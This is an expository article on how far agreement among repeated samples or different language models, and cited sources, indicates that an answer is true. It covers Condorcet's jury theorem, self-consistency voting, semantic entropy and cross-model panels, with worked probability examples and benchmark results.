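# Agreement between models and cited sources as measures of truth in language model answers

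## What agreement and citations can tell us about truth

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by generating text based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers usually read well, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. People mostly ask a model about things they don't know, so they have little basis for deciding whether to believe its answer.

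Researchers test language models by marking their answers against a key of known correct answers. For example, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The key for each pair was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so the key itself relied on agreement between people. Outside a test there is usually no key, but the asker can check whether other answers agree with the one they have, or whether a source supports it. These checks are appealing because the asker doesn't need to know the subject. Researchers disagree about how well either one measures truth.

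### One question, three signals

Albert Einstein did not fail mathematics at school, but the story that he did has circulated for decades. Someone who half remembers it might well ask a chatbot whether he failed. Suppose it answers "no".

The asker can repeat the question to the same model nineteen times. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the answers can differ, and perhaps 17 of the 20 are "no". Self-consistency means taking the most common answer. The term also refers to the share of samples that give that answer, here 85%.

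The asker can also put the question once to each of nine models trained by different companies. If seven answer "no", the cross-model agreement is seven ninths. A set of models whose answers are combined this way is called a panel, and its verdict is usually the majority answer.

Or the model may link its answer to a source, such as a biography. The asker can then check whether the page states or implies that Einstein passed. If it does, the citation supports the claim. If the page reports only that Einstein failed the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic in 1895, it concerns a different test and doesn't show whether he passed at school, even though the model's answer is true.

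Asking one model the same question repeatedly shows at most how consistent its answers are. Comparing answers from several models also draws on any differences in their training data and methods. A citation points to a text outside the models that a person can read, but that text can support a claim and still be wrong.

### Why agreement can be evidence

Agreement supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If two models jointly accept 60 out of every 100 true claims and 12 out of every 100 false ones, the ratio for their joint acceptance is 5. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds, a rule that List (2004) applies to juries and medical tests in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Someone who thought the claim as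 likely true as false should therefore move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%.

Suppose instead that the two models still accept 60 in 100 true claims together, but now also accept 40 in 100 false ones, perhaps because both learned the same popular errors. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the asker should be only 60% confident. In both cases the asker sees two models give the same answer. The cases differ only in how often the models accept a false claim together, which nobody can tell from the answers themselves.

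The same calculation applies to the other signals. Seventeen "no" answers out of twenty are good evidence about Einstein only if the model would have answered "no" much less often had he really failed. A biography that denies the story is good evidence if such a page would be hard to find had the story been true.

After agreement with a ratio of 5, an unlikely claim is also still less probable than a likely one. If the asker began at odds of 1 to 20, the agreement raises the odds only to 1 to 4, so the claim is still probably false.

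### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it, a group votes between two alternatives, one of them correct, under two conditions:

- Each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability is greater than one half.
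- The voters are right or wrong independently, so that learning that one of them got a question right does not change the chance that another did.

It follows that the probability of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the group grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties). The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the wrong side is less likely to come up more than half the time.

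Suppose nine voters are each right 68% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are. There are 126 ways to pick which five, and each has a probability of 0.68⁵ × 0.32⁴, or about 0.0015, so exactly five are right in 19.2% of cases. The figures for six, seven, eight and nine are 27.2%, 24.8%, 13.2% and 3.1%, so the majority is right about 87% of the time. With three such voters it would be right 76% of the time, and with 25 of them, 97%. If the first condition fails and each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

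The strength of the evidence from a particular split depends on the margin, which is the number of votes for the winning answer minus the number against it. List shows that when each voter is right with probability p, the likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. For p = 0.68, the base is 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. A five-to-four split has a margin of one, so it provides as much evidence as a single vote. A nine-to-nil split gives 2.125⁹, or about 884, which raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%.

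List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. Under this formula, the second verdict is more reliable because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12, provided that every juror is equally competent in both. Few people would believe this of a real jury, with good reason. A thousand independent jurors who are each right 68% of the time should split about 680 to 320, so a split of 507 to 493 suggests that the jurors don't meet the formula's assumptions.

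If the nine voters are instead nine copies of one voter, they always agree. The majority verdict is then that one voter's verdict, so it is right 68% of the time, and the ratio for a unanimous verdict falls from 884 to 2.125.

Real voters lie somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, share a language and ways of reasoning, and may all have sat in the same hot room. If a witness lied convincingly, the lie misled all of them. Language models that have no contact with each other's output can likewise have learned from much the same text.

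Applying the theorem separately to each set of circumstances doesn't solve the problem, even though votes may well be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed. In some circumstances the evidence is misleading, and voters do worse than chance. Suppose that on four questions in five the evidence is sound and each voter is right 80% of the time, while on the fifth it is misleading and each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is then right 68% of the time overall. A large panel does very well when the evidence is sound but almost always fails when it is misleading, so adding voters can't raise the panel's overall accuracy above 80%.

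| Nine voters, each right 68% of the time | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 87% | 99.9% |
| Misleading evidence on one question in five | 79% | 80% |
| Nine copies of one voter | 68% | 68% |

The right-hand column changes more than the middle one. Shared causes of error moderately reduce a majority's accuracy, but they do much more to weaken the inference that an answer must be true because all the models agree on it.

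### Witnesses and newspapers

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in terms of testimony. In the 1836 edition of *Elements of Rhetoric*, the logician Richard Whately argued that when many witnesses tell the same story without "previous concert", their agreement is evidence because they are unlikely to have all hit on the same falsehood by chance. He thought this could hold even if each witness was likelier to lie than to tell the truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that agreement among independent reports adds nothing unless each report has some credibility of its own. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) examines this thesis. A witness who would give the same report whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying ones together gives 1, so agreement among such witnesses adds no evidence. The philosopher George Campbell, whom Whately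 quoted, therefore went too far in holding that agreement would count even among witnesses who deserved no faith at all.

Whately's more modest claim holds when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two witnesses are asked what year Einstein left school, and each names the right year 30% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among twenty wrong years. They agree on the right year in 9% of cases and on a wrong year in about 2.5%, so when they agree they are right 79% of the time, even though each alone is usually wrong. If instead all their errors fall on the same wrong year, because a misprint has spread, they agree on that year in 49% of cases, and their agreement is right only about 16% of the time. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence on an open-ended question than on a yes-or-no question, unless one particular mistake is common.

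Hearing one witness twice is the extreme case of hearing witnesses who have conferred. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. He argues that the mental picture cannot confirm the first memory unless the picture can itself be tested, and he compares the attempt to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. Asking one model the same question twenty times is similar. With nine models, it is less clear whether the answers are independent. A citation at least gives the asker a source outside the model to check, though that source may contain errors.

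Dependence is a matter of degree, though, and a second report can add evidence even when it derives from the first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had warned novices against simply counting the experts on each side of a dispute. David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) grants that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. Suppose an editor has no reporters and only reprints stories from other papers, choosing 90 out of 100 true ones and 60 out of 100 false ones. Each reprint still multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1.5. It would add nothing if the editor reprinted true and false stories at the same rate.

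### Measuring the signals

To find out how well model agreement and citations indicate truth, researchers measure several things on questions that have an answer key.

Calibration is how well stated or implied confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A signal is well calibrated at 70% confidence if about 700 of every thousand answers given that confidence are correct. In one of Kohli's tests, which had three possible labels, all nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. By Kohli's calculation, independent voters of the same accuracy, about 68% each, would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Anyone who treated unanimity as near certainty would have been overconfident by about nine percentage points.

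A signal can also be useful for sorting answers without being well calibrated. Sorting is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, a signal that gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 98% would have a perfect score despite being badly calibrated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) built a detector that ranks claims two models both accept by how likely they are to be false. On the kinds of data it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one about four times in five. On new datasets,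 the score fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

Error correlation is how much more often two models are wrong on the same questions than chance would produce. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of the false claims put to it and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.05). If every error of the better model is also an error of the other, the figure is 5%. Gorbett and colleagues call this event false agreement and give its rate exactly. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the errors, it is

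p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.3, the rate of false agreement in this example is about 2.5%, five times what it would be if the models were independent. We therefore can't tell how often their agreement misleads from each model's accuracy alone. A less correlated model is not always a better choice, because it may be less accurate. Replacing the 5% model with a fully independent one that accepts 20% of false claims, four times as many, would reduce false agreement only from about 2.5% to 2%.

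## The case for asking one model many times

Asking a model the same question many times can filter out mistakes that it makes only some of the time, and many wrong answers are of this kind. For example, a model working through a sum may misread a number on one attempt and read it correctly on the next. If the model has learned a popular mistake, however, asking again may only produce the same mistake.

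### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with a definite final answer. It has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is known as a chain of thought.
2. Sample several responses at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At zero, the model always takes the word it rates most probable, so repeating the question would add almost nothing.
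3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

If m responses end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

â = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if response i ends in answer a and 0 if it doesn't.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

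The winning answer may be better than a single response, and its share of the votes may indicate how far to trust it. A method can do well at one of these uses and badly at the other.

### Why a model that is usually wrong can win the vote

Condorcet's theorem covers votes between two alternatives and assumes that each voter is right more than half the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win the vote.

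Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A single response is wrong 70% of the time. Among 40 responses, however, the right answer should appear about 12 times and each wrong answer about four times, and the right answer is the most common about 92% of the time. With 100 responses, it is the most common more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose that one wrong answer has a 40% chance of being given, the right answer still has 30%, and three other wrong answers have 10% each. With 40 responses, the leading wrong answer should get about 16 votes. The right answer wins only about 22% of the time, which is worse than its 30% chance with a single response. With 400 responses, the right answer wins less than 1% of the time. The winner's share of the vote is also misleading, because it is typically around 40% when the vote goes wrong in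 this example and around 30% when the vote goes right in the previous one.

Whether voting helps depends on how often a model's wrong answers agree, as well as on its accuracy. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a pool of 20 responses, eight of them right. A vote among nine drawn at random is right 97.8% of the time if the twelve wrong responses all differ, but 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether Einstein failed mathematics, all wrong votes go to the same answer, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) notes, so the model has to be right more than half the time on that question for voting to help.

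The number of responses needed depends mainly on the size of the lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent responses return the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the leader's margin in probability over the runner-up. The bound is cautious: in the first example above it takes about 330 responses to guarantee 99%, when 100 are enough. But it shows that halving the lead calls for about four times as many responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, find that the vote has usually settled within a few dozen. Beyond that point, its accuracy is limited to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

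The method relies on Wang and colleagues' empirical hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a mistake can produce almost any number.

### The original experiments

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports tests of the idea on four language models that are now several generations old. Each test drew 40 responses per question and took the most common answer, with results averaged over ten runs. The baseline was a single chain of thought at temperature zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

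Voting also helped models that were usually wrong, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. On the same problems, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, improved from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the much smaller UL2 improved from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM 540B generally gained less on questions of common sense and science. On the harder part of a school science test, for example, it improved from 85.2% to 88.7%.

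Most of the improvement came from varying the reasoning rather than from voting alone. When the researchers shuffled the order of the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, took one temperature-zero answer from each version and held a vote, accuracy on GSM8K was only 19.2%, against 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled chains of thought. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the response didn't help. With PaLM 540B, the best weighted version scored 74.1%, about the same as a plain count.

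The paper also contains early evidence for the second use. On GSM8K, the share of responses that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and the researchers suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence.

### Smaller gains on easy questions

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that stronger models have made the method wasteful. Loo drew up to 20 responses per question from two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of taking a plain vote. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.4 percentage points higher with 20 responses than with one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points with 15 responses, rising from 98% to 99.6%, but used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that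 models process and providers charge for).

These results are weak evidence against voting in general. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so its gain on HotpotQA amounts to one question. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 responses, which Loo attributes to noise from the extra attempts, but so small a drop could be chance. Pro could have gained at most two points, and voting removed about four fifths of its few errors. Loo does show that when a model already answers nearly everything correctly, most of the extra spending goes to confirming right answers.

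A better measure is the fraction of a model's errors that voting removes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this for eight set-ups of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On MATH-500, replacing one response with a vote of eight added 1.1 points for models that reason at length before answering and 3.5 points for the rest. The reasoning models started much closer to 100%, so both groups lost about a quarter of their errors. On four other tests, the fractions were lower, at about 16% and 9%.

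### Harder questions

Voting is still the standard approach in competition mathematics, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), and recent gains there are large. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took votes over 512 responses from open-weight models. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 16 responses from models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 responses from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table compares some of their results with the average accuracy of a single response.

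| Model and test | One response | Vote | Responses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 78.9% | 92.9% | 512 | Fu and colleagues |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, BeyondAIME (contest mathematics) | 59.4% | 70.0% | 16 | *HeavySkill* |
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 70.1% | 73.0% | 16 | *HeavySkill* |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 512 | Fu and colleagues |
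| GPT-5 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 85.6% | 86.4% | 16 | *HeavySkill* |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 81.5% | 78.8% | 16 | *HeavySkill* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 85.3% | 80.3% | 16 | *HeavySkill* |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 34.2% | 36.9% | 64 | Bahuguna |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 31.3% | 64 | Bahuguna |

The mathematics results fit the account of scattered errors. GPQA Diamond is less favourable to voting because each question has only three wrong answers, all designed to be plausible, so errors are more likely to coincide. Kimi K2's five-point loss there amounts to about ten questions. Some of the other figures are noisy because the test sets are small. On HMMT 2025, which has 30 problems, GPT-5's score fell from 89.8% to 86.7% with a vote among 16 answers, a difference of about one problem. Bahuguna's averages also don't show that voting made a right answer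 less likely on most individual questions.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 150 recent contest problems. A majority vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. A better method of choosing among the same responses could therefore have gained at most 9.3 points on these hard questions. When the right answer was present, the vote selected it about nine times in ten. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was missing from the sample more than half the time, so no selection rule could have recovered it. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the outcome. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Replacing the vote whenever at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer added 2.6 points.

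The main drawback is the extra computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, another mathematics contest, took 511 extra responses per question and 100 million extra tokens. Loo describes a 2023 method, Adaptive-Consistency, that reduces the computation by stopping sampling once the answers converge. It needs up to 7.9 times fewer responses and lowers accuracy by less than 0.1%.

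Another option is to give some responses more weight than others. Fu and colleagues scored each response by the probability the model assigned to the words in its final section, kept the top tenth and took a weighted vote among those. On HMMT 2025, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% with a plain vote to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%. Althoubi kept every response and tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight set-ups and five tests. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Discarding responses may work where weighting them doesn't, but without an answer key, users couldn't have known in advance which of Fu's two models would benefit.

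### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Agreement seems more useful for sorting answers than for improving them. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and measured how well agreement among eight responses separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500, and between 0.81 and 0.89 across the other four tests. This is strong evidence for using agreement to sort answers, at least on questions whose answers a program can match exactly.

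Multiple-choice questions limit any such signal because a model can be right by luck. Althoubi derives the limit for a model that knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If c is the chance of a lucky guess and a is the model's overall accuracy, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

The first term covers right answers that the model reached without guessing, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong one. The second covers lucky guesses, which even a perfect signal can't distinguish from unlucky ones, so it ranks them above wrong answers only half the time. Google's Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Its agreement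 AUROC was only 0.605, but the most it could have reached was about 0.735.

However, an answer's share of the votes may not match its probability of being right. In the example with seven scattered wrong answers, the winner usually has about 30% of the votes but is right 92% of the time. Converting shares into probabilities therefore requires an answer key for similar questions.

### Free text

Most answers people want from a chatbot are sentences, and two sentences rarely match word for word. Wang, Wei and colleagues noted that their approach could extend to free text if there were a good way to measure whether two responses agree. Most later methods use agreement to flag doubtful answers rather than to choose better ones.

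SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks each sentence of a response by sampling more responses to the same prompt and measuring how far they agree with that sentence. *BEACON* (2026), which presents a rival detector, lists three ways to measure this agreement: counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of meaning, and using a model trained to recognise contradictions. The reasoning is that "knowledgeable generations are more self-consistent" (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026). If a biography gives a birth year and further samples give several other years, the model has probably made the year up.

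Semantic entropy, the subject of a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely whole answers spread in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group answers that mean the same. A language model checks whether each new answer implies a representative of an existing group and is implied by it. If no group fits, the answer starts a new one.
3. Take the share p of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out.

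In an example from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model asked for the capital of Canada answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A vote would have returned Toronto, but the entropy is a reason not to trust any of the answers. Four answers of Ottawa would give an entropy of zero even if they were worded differently, but so would four answers of Toronto, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

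Farquhar and colleagues therefore claimed success only on confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their main result was that semantic entropy detects these without an answer key, including on new kinds of question. Later researchers tried to reduce the computation it needs and make it more precise. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed probes that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the measure to single claims by drawing 25 responses and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

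Results on newer tests are mixed. On the benchmark in *BEACON*, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579, both not far above chance. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825. These figures come from the paper that proposed the combined detector, and the older methods might do better on another benchmark. Althoubi found averages of 0.83 to 0.88 for entropy over answers that a program could match exactly, which suggests that much of the signal may be lost when agreement has to be judged by meaning.

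Cross-examination uses different questions to find disagreement. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model acts as examiner and another as witness, though the same model can play both roles. The examiner writes questions about a claim the witness has made, may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the witness claims that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it answers that beards were not common among emperors and that no known record shows Augustus with one, and the examiner rejects the claim.

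The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. With ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in both roles, the examiner rejected 71% to 77% of the false claims, and 75% to 85% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims. Taking the majority verdict from several examinations raised the detection rate to as much as 84%, depending on the collection. Like semantic entropy, the procedure estimates confidence and doesn't supply a better answer. Its advantage is that it can catch a false claim the model repeats every time, because the model may still contradict that claim when asked about something related.

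## The case for agreement among different models

Another way to catch a mistake that one model keeps making is to ask a different model. *SAC3* (2023) gives the example of a model that consistently answers that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. It is divisible by neither, and a second model correctly answers that it is prime.

Agreement among separately trained models may be better evidence than agreement among repeated samples from one model, because a model trained on other data, or in another way, may not have learned the same false rule. If different models make different mistakes, they agree only when they are right, and Whately thought agreement was strong evidence under these conditions. The case for panels of models therefore depends on how often the models share their mistakes.

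### Catching mistakes that one model repeats

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two ways of using ten responses to a question. The first took all ten from one model and measured how much they differed in meaning. The second took two from each of five small models and measured how much the tested model's answers differed from those of the others. On average, the second measure separated right answers from wrong ones better on all ten tasks, with the largest gain in AUROC, 0.15, on HotpotQA. It was especially useful where self-consistency fails. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

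The gains were uneven. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close to guessing. Disagreement is also weak evidence of error when a question has many good answers, since two accurate summaries of an article may have few words or points in common.

One answer from a second model can be a better sign of whether the first model is correct than ten samples from the first model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared semantic entropy over ten samples with checking whether another model gave the same answer. The check had the higher AUROC on three of four tests, with the clearest advantage on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.728). However, the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first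 in all of these comparisons, so some of the advantage may come from its greater knowledge rather than its independence.

Gorbett and Jana also tried a signal that takes less compute, which is how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. A second model is little help if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the first. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, on which the two were about equally accurate, the signal had an AUROC of only 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.847.

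*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that existing detectors already come close to the best performance that one model's samples allow, and that a weighted average of agreement within the model and agreement with a second model can perform better.

Testing whether agreement among models indicates accuracy requires an independent answer key. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2025) had four older models write probability questions for each other. They counted the majority answer as reliable if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the question, so they tested agreement with one more model rather than accuracy.

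### Liu's jury

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the most detailed case for panels. The main experiment has three steps:

1. The model Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidate solutions to a problem.
2. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work.
3. Each candidate gets a point for every one of these models that reached the same final answer, and the candidate with the most points wins. If there is a tie, the answer that Qwen gave more often wins.

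Liu compares this method with self-consistency. Both choose from the same 12 candidates, so neither can exceed the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. The last column of the table gives that limit.

| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Panel | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
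| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, the panel gained 20 points and chose a right answer whenever the pool contained one. But that gain is only six problems. The gain of 7.2 points on OlympiadBench is firmer evidence because it amounts to nearly 50 problems. The gain on GPQA Diamond is about five questions and isn't statistically significant. When Liu repeated the experiment with candidates from DeepSeek-V3.2, the panel again gained 20 points on AIME 2024, and it gained a statistically significant 6.6 points on GPQA Diamond.

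Other ways of choosing an answer did no better. When Qwen scored its own candidates from 0 to 10, the top-scoring one was right on only 30.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Liu also tried four models trained specifically to score solutions, and none beat the panel on any of four tests. Even with 32 samples from Qwen, self-consistency reached only 43.3% on AIME 2024, while a plain vote among the four answering models, with one answer each, reached 70.0%.

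However, these results don't show that a panel beats its best member. Liu says a vote doesn't beat the best member when the members differ greatly in strength. On a set of 164 programming problems, the panel solved 90.9% and its best member 93.3%. On AIME 2024, removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the four-model panel raised the vote's accuracy from 70% to 77%. Liu argues that people rarely know in advance which model is best, and that the level of agreement is informative even if voting doesn't improve accuracy.

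Self-consistency in the main experiment also used only Qwen's answers, so the panel may have won partly because it included stronger models. Liu's best control for this sampled each of the four models repeatedly, held a vote within each set of answers and averaged the four results. It compared that average with votes among different models, which kept the voters' average accuracy equal. On AIME 2024, votes among different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher, depending on the number of votes. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. With strength held equal, using different models clearly helped on only one of these three tests.

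Liu also measured the error correlations directly. They averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different developers. Correlations were lower between less closely related models, as expected under the argument for panels, but 0.47 is still far from independence.

### The shared-error floor

When every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer, their agreement conceals the error. Liu calls the share of questions on which this happens the shared-error floor, and predicts it from three quantities:

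- a, the average accuracy of the members
- ρ, the average correlation between their errors
- s, the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the others

The calculation assumes that questions vary in difficulty. On any one question, all members have the same probability of being right, but that probability varies between questions around the average a (following a beta distribution). The more it varies, the more often the models fail together on the hard questions. For M models, the floor is

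sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1,

where k = 1/ρ − 1. The product is the all-wrong rate, meaning the share of questions on which every model is wrong. The term sᴹ is the probability that they then all give the shared wrong answer.

For four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is about 2.33 and the product is 0.300 × 0.510 × 0.623 × 0.694, or about 6.6%. The first model is wrong 30% of the time. The second is wrong 51% of the time when the first is wrong, and the third is wrong 62% of the time when the first two are wrong. Multiplying 6.6% by 0.5⁴ gives a floor of about 0.4%. If errors were independent, every factor in the product would be 0.3 and the floor would be about 0.05%, so the correlation makes a shared error about eight times as likely.

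The value of s matters even more. On a yes-or-no question, s is 1 and the floor rises to 6.6%. On other factual questions, s may be close to 1 if the models have all learned the same popular error.

Liu measured the floor by having the four models answer the questions directly, without a pool of candidates.

| Test | All four agree | Right when all agree | Floor, measured | Floor, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
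| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | 1.6% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The floor is near zero on the AIME contests and MATH-500, where the models' wrong answers tend to differ. It isn't near zero on every mathematics benchmark, though, and is higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA Diamond. A low floor doesn't make a unanimous answer reliable. On GPQA Diamond, the models all gave the same wrong answer on only 3% of the questions, but they agreed so rarely that these errors made up 23% of their unanimous answers.

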